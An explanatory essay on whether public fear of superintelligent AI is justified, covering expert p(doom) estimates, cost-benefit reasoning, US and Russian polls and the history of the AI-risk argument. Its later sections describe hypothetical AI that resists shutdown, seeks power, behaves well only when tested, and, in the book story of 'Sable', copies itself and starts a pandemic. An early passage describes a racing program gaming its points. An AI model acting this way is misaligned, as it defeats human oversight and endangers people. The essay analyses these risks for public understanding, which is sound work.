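# Whether public worry about machines surpassing human intelligence is justified, and who can judge the risk

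## What it means for this worry to be justified

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that could do most intellectual work about as well as a skilled person, and then AI that could do it far better. Most Americans now tell pollsters they fear that AI could threaten human survival, but experts disagree about whether that fear is justified. Some of the people who study or build AI think these efforts could end humanity. Others think that prospect is so remote that worrying about it distracts from the harm AI already does.

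The dispute drew much more public attention in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces both posts. In his, Hubinger put the chance above 10% within a decade, called the risk from present models low, and said he was worried about a much more capable kind of system that does not exist yet. Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, and many readers took Hubinger's reply for either a blunder or a marketing ploy.

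### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a skilled human. Definitions vary, and often differ between surveys about when AGI will arrive. Superintelligence would come later. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of it as a system that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The route to superintelligence that most worries Hubinger is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the same.

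Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend, which is harder than it sounds. Brookings describes a program that developers trained to collect points in a racing game, assuming that points meant winning. The program learned to go round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. The worry is about the same kind of mistake in a system more capable than the people trying to correct it.

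Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it similarly, as advanced systems operating outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. It allows that this could happen because people deliberately release a highly autonomous system, without any rebellion by the machine. Misuse is a separate danger, in which people keep control of a powerful system and use it to make, say, a biological weapon.

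An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Forecasting requires a more exact definition. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues counted an event as an existential catastrophe only if humanity died out, or if world output stayed below $1 trillion a year or population stayed below one million for at least a million years. A plague that killed nine in ten people would not qualify if humanity recovered over some centuries.

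P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people mean literal extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that many experts give no time frame, and that their figures depend heavily on their assumptions about how AI will develop and how institutions will respond. Hubinger's figure is for extinction within ten years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave Axios 25% for things going "really, really badly". News stories print such figures side by side, even though people are estimating different things.

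How much people disagree about the risk from AI can depend on which outcomes they are asked about and over what period. In 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 22 people with opposed views. The sceptical group's median forecast of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.12%, while the concerned group's was 20%, more than a hundred times as high. When asked about a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population, the sceptical group gave 30% and the concerned group 40%.

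### Four questions that the debate runs together

Someone who asks whether the fear is justified may want to know how probable the catastrophe is, how bad it would be, whether anyone can do anything useful about it, or whether people ought to accept the risk. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

Elon Musk's estimate of the risk has hardly changed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*, reported that he gave those odds of AI "going bad" while he was raising billions for his own AI company, xAI. He repeated the estimate to The Economist in July 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'*, he also predicted that humans would no longer run the world in a decade, and thought "incredible abundance for all" was the more likely outcome. His estimate is within Hubinger's range or above it. Yet Musk wants to keep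 developing AI, Hubinger stays at Anthropic because he believes it is trying its best, and Coxon has left and thinks a temporary ban on improving AI models may be necessary.

They differ partly over severity. Musk can describe a world that humans no longer run and still expect to like it. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that same September, expects that superintelligence built without better alignment would mean permanent loss of control, and that most people could then die. They also differ over what anyone can do. Musk said that he could not stop AI even if he wanted to, as MyJoyOnline's *'Let's enjoy the ride' says Elon Musk, as AI fears mount* reported. He also said that people probably should not press a stop button even if there were one, according to *Elon Musk, interviu* on the Romanian site CursDeGuvernare. Evidence that governments could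 slow AI down would refute his claim about feasibility, but not his view that the gamble is acceptable.

*马斯克最新访谈*, by Zhao (赵), reports that when an interviewer asked Musk whether he would board a rocket with a 10% to 20% chance of exploding and killing him, he said he would. Unlike the rocket's passenger, a developer of superintelligence would accept the danger for everybody, not just for himself. Axios instead compares the risk to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, which almost nobody would tolerate.

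People who think a catastrophe is unlikely can also consider the risk serious, even though others in the debate class them as unworried. One sceptic in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues wrote "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying.

Others grant the danger but deny that it deserves much attention now. In July 2025, Brookings conceded that building superintelligence before anyone had made progress on alignment would be extremely risky, but ranked the problem below more urgent harms because such systems seemed remote. That premise now looks weak, since it rested partly on the claim that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research, and within about a year Axios was describing large advances in exactly that. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs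 an argument that does not depend on dates. On this argument, AI can threaten humanity's existence only through human frailty (roughly, the failings of the people who build and use it). Society already has good reasons to reduce those failings, so there is little need to put much effort into scenarios of superintelligence as such. The last step is the weak one, as the paper acknowledges, because ordinary work on human failings might not address the particular failings that matter most with a superintelligent system.

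### Three senses of "justified"

A worry includes a belief that something could happen and a degree of concern about it, and it usually motivates the worrier to act. Each of these parts can be justified when the others are not. The belief is justified if evidence supports it, the concern if it is proportionate to the stakes, and the motivation if it leads to sensible action.

Whether the belief behind a worry is justified depends on the reasons for it, not on whether it turns out to be true. A man who believes his wiring is faulty only because a fortune-teller said so has no good reason for his belief, even if the wiring is faulty. His neighbour, whose wiring an electrician inspected last month, has good reason to trust it, even if the electrician missed a fault. In the same way, someone who fears AI only because of a film could turn out to be right without having had a good reason. Nor would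 humanity's survival show that the worry was unjustified, since a danger with a 10% chance of occurring fails to occur nine times in ten.

You cannot tell from a probability alone how well-founded it is. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology explains why with a six-sided die. The reader has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Judging by those sides, the chance of rolling a star is one in three. But only one of the six sides definitely has a star, so the evidence in favour amounts to 1/6. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 is ignorance, which imagining rolls of the die will not reduce.

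Lohn then splits an expert's view into three parts that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. An expert who says 25% may mean 0.25, 0.75 and 0, and so claim to know the odds. The same 25% can also come from 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. This second expert has almost no evidence either way, and the 25% reflects only the ratio between two tiny amounts. Axios similarly observes that inside the laboratories a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders take it for a measured failure rate.

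Worry is proportionate when it matches both the chance and the size of the loss, so a small chance of a very large loss can deserve a lot of concern. Acting sensibly is harder still, because someone with a well-founded belief and proportionate concern can still support a useless law. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulty for governments as an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early may entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

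### When a precaution is worth its cost

There is a simple rule for linking the size of a risk to the effort it deserves. A precaution is worth taking when

reduction in probability × loss > cost of the precaution.

The rule considers how much prevention would reduce the probability of harm. It therefore justifies no spending to prevent a grave danger that nobody can lessen, but it may justify some spending on a slight danger if the remedy is cheap.

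Suppose a town would lose $10 million if the old dam above it failed. Engineers put the chance of failure over the next ten years at 1%, and a $20,000 repair would cut it to 0.5%. The repair would reduce the expected loss by $50,000 (0.005 × $10 million), so the town should pay for it. If the repair cost $80,000, the town should not pay for it, even though the dam would be just as dangerous.

Now suppose the engineers disagree by a factor of a hundred, with estimates running from 0.1% to 10%.

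| Chance of failure without the repair | Reduction from halving it | Expected loss avoided | Result for a $20,000 repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05 points | $5,000 | costs four times what it saves |
| 1% | 0.5 points | $50,000 | saves 2.5 times its cost |
| 10% | 5 points | $500,000 | saves 25 times its cost |

The town can decide on the repair without knowing which engineer is right. If it gives the most pessimistic engineer a 4% chance of being right and the most optimistic a 96% chance, the repair still avoids $24,800 of expected loss and pays for itself. High estimates dominate this kind of average even when they get little weight. This is also the rule's weakness, because anyone could force a precaution on the town by naming a large enough number, so it matters a great deal whether evidence supports the high estimate.

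The Stanford economist Charles Jones applies the same reasoning to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Jones then adjusts for how much safety the money can buy. His baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction over about a decade. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year. The figure drops to 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%, and to zero if the risk is 0.1%, because even the first dollar would then buy too little safety to justify the lost consumption.

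In Jones's model, recommended spending rises from nothing to a large share of national income as the risk rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, and expert estimates fall on both sides of that range. Jones also ran ten million simulations, drawing the risk evenly from 0% to 2% and varying the other assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs. Jones chose the ranges himself, so the averages mostly show what follows from his assumptions. He counts only the lives of people now alive, and adding even a modest concern for future generations nearly doubles the baseline figure.

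Jones assumes that companies will develop AI and asks how much to spend on safety, which is a different calculation from whether to run the risk at all. In earlier work, he found that fairly large one-off risks of killing everyone could be worth taking if AI also made people live longer. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) want developers to go slowly until the risk is negligible, for example below 0.001% a century. Hubinger's estimate for a single decade is more than ten thousand times that. No measurement of p(doom) would settle this disagreement, because it is about how to weigh benefits to some people against the loss of everyone. The rule compares totals and does not account for who bears the loss or who agreed to it.

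### Who counts as an expert

Someone has to estimate both the probability of harm and the effect of a precaution, and the people called "experts" belong to groups that know quite different things.

AI researchers work on AI methods or publish about them, whether or not they study the risks. They know how the systems work, but *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that many had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. AI safety researchers study or try to prevent harm from advanced AI, and they know those ideas well. People who were already worried are presumably more likely to choose that career, so the group's average level of concern partly reflects who joins.

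Insiders are current or former employees of the companies that build the most capable models. They may see systems before the public does and hear what colleagues say in private. Many also have money or a reputation that depends on how the public sees their employer. Coxon is both an insider and an AI researcher, and Hubinger is both an insider and a safety researcher, so either man could fall into more than one survey category.

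Superforecasters are generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. No one has such a record on human extinction, and people disagree about how far superforecasters' skill carries over to that subject. Risk specialists study how to assess rare, severe hazards of any kind, often without special knowledge of AI. Some of them object to the usual question of how probable a disaster is. Lohn cites Terje Aven, a former president of the Society for Risk Analysis, who wants uncertainty to replace probability in the definition of risk.

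Who is on a panel can therefore affect its answer. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, while the concerned participants all came through referrals from staff of the funder, Open Philanthropy, and people in the wider effective altruism movement. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar division in an earlier, larger tournament. Specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run, and four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, barely changed either group's views.

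## What the public says it fears

Five days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the London firm Public First began polling Americans for *Politico* on whether advanced AI could destroy humanity. By then the argument had spread well beyond the AI industry. Coxon had written that the people building the technology "earnestly believe that it could kill us all", and Evan Hubinger had put the chance at more than 10%. Then Anthropic's Dario Amodei published a long essay asking America's top AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed it (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026).

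Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill that month to ban the development of superintelligence, and President Trump rejected the idea because he wanted America to lead the AI race, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). In November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that humanity could lose control of self-improving AI. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, responded by calling for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Sanders also responded, citing the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10% to 20%.

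### The autumn polls

Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. According to the Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Landymore reports that another 22% saw a very small risk or none.

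The fear crosses party lines. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 70% saw at least a moderate risk, as did 60% of Trump voters, even though Trump plays the danger down. In each group, 17% chose "almost certain". The groups differed somewhat more over what to do, with 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters wanting a pause in development.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll published on 30 September, found that 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Together, these groups made up 73% of adults, while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, also reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, although Americans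 were optimistic about scientific advances in AI.

In October, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked adults about the speed of AI development. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 64% said it was "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About three-quarters of Democrats chose "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans.

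Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Yet in the *Politico* poll, about half thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26% took the warnings for marketing. These answers are compatible, since someone can believe that Amodei is afraid and still not trust him to put safety before his company.

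### Which fear people mean

A person who chooses "too fast" might be thinking of jobs, children, the environment or human extinction. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up the film *The Terminator*, in which, as he put it, "the robots came back and killed everybody". Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who regularly uses AI in her work, was most concerned about its effects on children.

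When pollsters ask people to choose between misuse and autonomous AI, more choose misuse. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% said they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% said they worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so. Respondents had to choose one, so the 33% are not the only people worried about autonomous AI. Still, much of the public's fear is about people misusing AI, which is a different danger from the one Coxon and Hubinger described.

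Many Americans have worried for some time about losing control of AI. In August 2025, Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* reported that 67% expected AI to have unpredictable consequences that people would ultimately be unable to control. That wording covers both a financial crash set off by trading software and a superintelligence that resists human control. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting the workforce.

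Fear for jobs is at least as common, but how many people report it depends on whose jobs the question mentions. In the August 2025 survey, 71% were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. In June 2026, 53% were concerned that it could put them or someone in their household out of work, according to Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026). The ten months between the surveys may explain some of the difference, but people may also find it easier to imagine strangers losing their jobs than to imagine losing their own.

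Chapman University surveys Americans about their fears every year, and in April 2026 it asked specifically about AI for the first time. The Greek site Gazzetta reports in *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* that 51.9% of the 1,221 adults surveyed were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm the political process, and 49.7% that it would harm the economy. Those fears ranked third and seventh overall. Corrupt government officials came first, at 61.1%, and American involvement in another world war second, at 58%.

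### Whether the fear has grown

Americans told pollsters they feared for humanity's future long before September 2026. In May 2023, 61% said AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). That figure and Quinnipiac's 73% don't establish a rise, because the 2023 poll asked about a threat to civilisation and Quinnipiac asked about concern for human survival.

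YouGov asks people how worried they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In an early poll of 20,810 adults in 2023, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, or 46% in all. By 20 November 2023 the total had slipped to 43% in a sample of 1,989 (YouGov, 2023). It fell to 36% among 1,110 adults at the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs. In mid-2025, YouGov reported that it had risen again since March.

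The drop from 43% to 36% is probably too big to be sampling error, and AI systems improved a great deal over the same period, so public concern does not simply rise as AI improves. It may depend more on how much alarming news people have seen lately, in which case a poll taken the week after Coxon's post would measure concern near a peak.

Other evidence suggests that the public's unease began before the September episode. In an Economist/YouGov poll in May 2026, 71% said AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). That is higher than AP-NORC's 64% in October, although the questions may have differed. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI had cooled after two years of improvement, especially among young adults. When Quinnipiac asked in March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily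 lives, the answers hardly changed, with 53% expecting more harm in September. Coxon's resignation may still have raised fear of extinction specifically, but measuring that would require asking the same question about extinction shortly before and after it.

### A Russian poll

Russians also take the danger of losing control of AI seriously. From 3 to 6 November 2026, the pollster Russian Field and the science site Naked Science asked 1,800 adults online whether fears of AI development escaping human control were justified or exaggerated. According to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026), 18% said definitely justified, 41% said more justified than not, and 31% said exaggerated. The margin of error was 2.31 points.

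This wording comes closer than the American questions to measuring whether people think the worry is justified. How afraid people are can differ from how afraid they think it is reasonable to be. The question also covers only loss of control, so the 59% who answered yes did not necessarily believe that anyone would die.

Among Russians, 68% of those over 60 called the fears justified, compared with 49% of those under 30. In the AP-NORC poll, by contrast, Americans under 30 were more concerned than those over 60. The two polls asked about different things, so this may not be a real difference between the countries. Still, the results make it hard to explain the fear by age alone, whether as old people's distrust of new technology or as young people's anxiety about their future.

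### What "concerned" means

A person might tell a pollster they are "very concerned" because they think extinction is likely, or because they think it is unlikely but would be terrible. A sceptic who regards even a 1% risk as high could be among Quinnipiac's 73%. Someone who put the risk at 20% but thought nothing could be done might say "not so concerned".

More people agree with a mild claim about extinction than with a strong one. The results below come from different polls and samples, so the differences between them are approximate.

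| What respondents said | Share | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac, September 2026 |
| At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% | *Politico*, September 2026 |
| At least a significant risk | 37% | *Politico*, September 2026 |
| Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% | The Argument, May–June 2026 |
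| Almost certain that AI will destroy humanity | 17% | *Politico*, September 2026 |

Most Americans say they are concerned about AI threatening human survival, but only about a quarter of voters have called extinction likely. These answers are hard to compare with an expert's p(doom), because one respondent may mean 5% by "moderate" and another 40%. The time frames also differ. Hubinger's estimate covers ten years, while the *Politico* results specify no time frame, so a person who is "almost certain" that AI will destroy humanity might mean within five hundred years.

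People also seem willing to state a level of concern without having a settled view of the facts. Only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer about the threat to human survival, but 13% had no opinion on whether AI would do more harm than good in their own daily lives, a subject much closer to their experience. Saying how worried you are is easier than judging whether a technology's benefits outweigh its harms.

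### How the options change the answer

The *Politico* poll offered a choice between pausing development because AI is already "good enough" and continuing because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. Respondents chose the pause by 48% to 31%. Quinnipiac offered four options later the same month, and only 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47% preferred to slow down.

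Many people who choose a pause over carrying on may want something in between. CBS News likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. The gap between 48% and 30% is about eight times *Politico*'s margin of error, but that margin covers only chance in sampling, not the effect of the wording. The phrase "good enough" is also a problem, because someone who thinks today's AI is bad and dangerous could want a pause but disagree with the reason offered for it.

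Respondents sometimes also accept statements that seem to conflict. The news site Yahoo and the pollster YouGov surveyed 1,770 adults between 23 and 27 October 2025. According to Android Central (2025), most expected AI to destroy humanity one day, but 61% also thought it likely that AI would "never surpass human intelligence". At least a tenth of the sample must have given both answers. They may have had a consistent view, for instance that people will start a nuclear war using AI that is less intelligent than they are. But some people tend to agree with whatever a pollster suggests, especially on a subject they have rarely thought about. Either way, people who fear that AI will destroy humanity do not always fear superintelligence.

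### What people raise without being asked

A poll question about extinction prompts people to think about it briefly, but the worry they report may have little effect on their politics. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports the magazine's poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted between 29 May and 3 June. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Only about 2% did both, while 25% thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

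The headline's claim that these voters "don't care" goes too far. Some may expect extinction in the distant future but worry more about this month's rent, and others may leave AI off the list because no candidate seems able to do anything about it. Many of the 27% may never have considered the matter until the pollster asked, and may have chosen "likely" without much conviction. The poll cannot separate these explanations. It also came three months before Coxon's post, and Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, expects opinion to move quickly if the danger stops seeming theoretical.

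Extinction caused by AI or other technology also worries fewer people than some other dangers do. YouGov polling in early 2023 found that at least four other possible causes of human extinction concerned more Americans than AI did. In a later YouGov survey about technology in general, 41% were concerned that some technology would end the human race, compared with 84% about misinformation and 83% about personal privacy.

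### Fearing AI and using it

Many people who say they fear AI also use it. In the Yahoo/YouGov survey, 58% of adults had used a chatbot. Of those users, 85% had found chatbots helpful and only 15% felt mostly negative about the experience (YouGov 2025). By March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll had reported that Americans were using AI more but viewing it less favorably. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that in August, half of Americans described themselves as worried about AI, as did 48% of those who used it every day. The Chapman survey found a wider gap on harm to politics, which 46% of people who used AI at least weekly feared, compared with 55% of those who never used it.

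Continued use of chatbots is weak evidence that worried users don't mean what they say. It would be fair to doubt someone who feared being killed by today's chatbots but kept using them, but the danger Hubinger described comes from future systems. A person who gives up ChatGPT loses a useful tool without noticeably reducing the chance of catastrophe, just as one commuter who stops driving has no noticeable effect on global warming.

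Asking what people would give up for safety would better show how strongly they feel. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. But people who already think AI is moving too fast wouldn't be giving up anything they value if it slowed down.

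## The case that worry comes from seeing where AI is heading

Many of the people most worried about AI think that anyone who looks hard at where the technology is going will worry, and that others are complacent only because they haven't understood it. Geoffrey Hinton applies a version of this view to politicians. In Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, he says that China's leaders understand AI and its dangers much better because many of them are engineers.

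The claim that people worry about AI because they see where it is heading depends on an argument about the technology itself. The argument is that AI will come to surpass humans, that its goals may differ from the ones its developers intended, that humans may be unable to correct it, and that the resulting loss would be permanent. Both the claim and parts of the argument are almost as old as the computer.

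### Early warnings and the charge of complacency

The British mathematician Alan Turing thought most scientists were complacent about what computers could do. In a 1951 BBC talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, he said that ordinary people heard about computers' abilities and took the machines for a sort of brain. Most scientists knew something of how the machines worked and thought this belief close to superstition. They agreed with Ada Lovelace, who had written a century earlier that a computing machine could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing accepted that people used computers this way in 1951, but thought they could be used differently. If machines ever became more intelligent than people, he expected it to happen within a thousand years, and he called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote". Speakers on the subject usually comforted their listeners by naming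 some human ability that no machine could imitate, but Turing refused to do so.

In another talk that year, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he asked his audience to suppose that people had built thinking machines. He expected the machines to "outstrip our feeble powers" before long, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that they would take control at some stage. He did not explain why they would use their abilities that way, or what would happen to people if they did.

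Nine years later, Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), instead criticized the many members of the public who had "pooh-poohed the dangers". In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he wrote that ordinary people thought machines incapable of originality, and so assumed that humans could always step in and change what a machine was doing. His counterexample was a checkers program that could beat the person who wrote it after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

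Turing described a public that took the computer for a brain, while Wiener described one that took it for an obedient tool. Neither offered evidence of what the public thought, and each blamed whichever group disagreed with him.

Wiener added the important point that a machine can be dangerous without being more intelligent than people. It only has to pursue a badly specified goal faster than people can understand what it is doing. A bottle factory programmed to maximise output could bankrupt its owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that has learned strategy from war games could win by the games' scoring while destroying the country it was defending.

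In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, gave an early account of recursive self-improvement. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

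Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that later writers often leave out that condition. They also tend to omit the essay's opening sentence, in which Good says that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. Good saw the danger but wanted to build the machine anyway because he thought humanity needed its help. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, but no one did. His former assistant told Barrat that Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion.

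In 2014, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell made the charge of complacency explicit in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, published in the *Independent*. They wrote that if an advanced alien civilisation announced that it would arrive in a few decades, people would not just promise to leave the lights on, yet this was more or less how the world was preparing for AI. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER) lists the article as *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligence Machines*.

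The four complained that there was little serious research on the danger outside a few non-profit institutes, and they named CSER as one of these. Hawking, Russell and Tegmark were CSER advisers, so they had some stake in the matter, but anyone could check the complaint by counting researchers. But a lack of research is weaker evidence of complacency, because scientists can also neglect a problem when nobody will fund work on it or when they can't see how to start.

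### The argument step by step

The argument starts from the possibility that AI will surpass people at most intellectual work, including AI research. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) gives physical reasons to think this could happen. A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, and its neurons fire at most hundreds of times a second. A computer can fill a warehouse, and its chips can run about ten million times as fast as a neuron fires. Faster parts don't guarantee better thinking, but they make it hard to believe that human ability is the upper limit. Companies also stand to make a lot of money by building AI that exceeds it.

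Good's intelligence explosion is less certain, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. If a new system doubles the speed of research but the next improvement takes three times as much research, that improvement will take longer to arrive than the previous one. Carlsmith's argument doesn't require an explosion or the early arrival of AGI, although he thinks rapid progress would leave less time to learn from mistakes. Russell told Obsolete that the case "isn't about imminence", and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said that the possibility of AGI within the next 30 years would be enough to justify many people working on it.

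The AI may then pursue goals that nobody intended. Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on AI, stresses the subgoals that a system would form while pursuing a goal people had given it. Brookings reports that he calls survival the most dangerous of these. An AI that runs a delivery network can't keep parcels moving once someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even if nobody trained it to value its own existence. Money, computing power and influence are also useful for almost any goal, so systems with different goals could all have reasons to seek power.

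Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) put more weight on how little developers control the goals themselves. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Kraus (2025) reviews in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, describes AI systems as "grown, not crafted". Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what it will do. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which favoured humans who survived and reproduced but left them craving ice cream. Similarly, training that rewards helpfulness could produce a system with a different goal that happened to coincide with helpfulness during training.

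Kraus replies that developers can pause AI development to run tests and make changes, whereas no engineer oversaw evolution. This is a real difference, but how much it helps depends on whether the tests would reveal a bad goal.

Unintended goals would matter much less if people could always correct them. Wiener worried that machines would act too fast for people to do so, while Carlsmith worries that they would resist. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread, whereas a power-seeking AI would work against the people who wanted to stop it. It might also hide what it was doing. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) includes among its preconditions that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Such a system could behave well whenever developers were testing it, so good test results would be weak evidence of how it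 would behave afterwards.

The last step in the argument is that the loss would be permanent. People recover from most disasters because survivors can rebuild and change the rules. An AI that had taken power from people would have a reason to keep it and the means to do so.

Permanent loss of control could turn out not to be a catastrophe if the AI used the world well. Some people expect it would, because they think any sufficiently intelligent mind will discover what is right and act on it. Carlsmith disagrees. He argues that if you program a system to lose at chess, making it more intelligent will not lead it to see that it ought to win. He accepts that people might one day be right to share power with AI, but wants them to do so by choice.

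### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect everyone to die

Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain of every step after the first. They write that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They expect someone to build it eventually but don't predict when, and they are not afraid of present systems. They want an international treaty that would monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down any research that could lead to superintelligence. Their colleague Aaron Scher made a milder claim to TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, saying that building superintelligence with current methods would go "catastrophically wrong".

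Kraus thinks Yudkowsky and Soares leave three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what will happen before anyone builds one. On the second question, they compare humanity to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. Their book includes a story about an AI called Sable that steals a copy of itself, gets access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Kraus observes that better security could stop Sable at each step. He adds that by then there could be billions of other capable AI agents, some of which might help people resist.

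Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humans wouldn't know how to keep those other agents on their side. That is true only if alignment has failed for nearly all of those agents, so Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence that AI would win depends heavily on their confidence that alignment is hard.

The most hopeful objection is that people could use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that any AI able to solve alignment would be too dangerous to trust. They also say that methods that work on AI too weak to kill everyone may fail on the first AI strong enough to do so. Kraus sees no clear reason to expect such a sharp divide between the two unless abilities jump suddenly.

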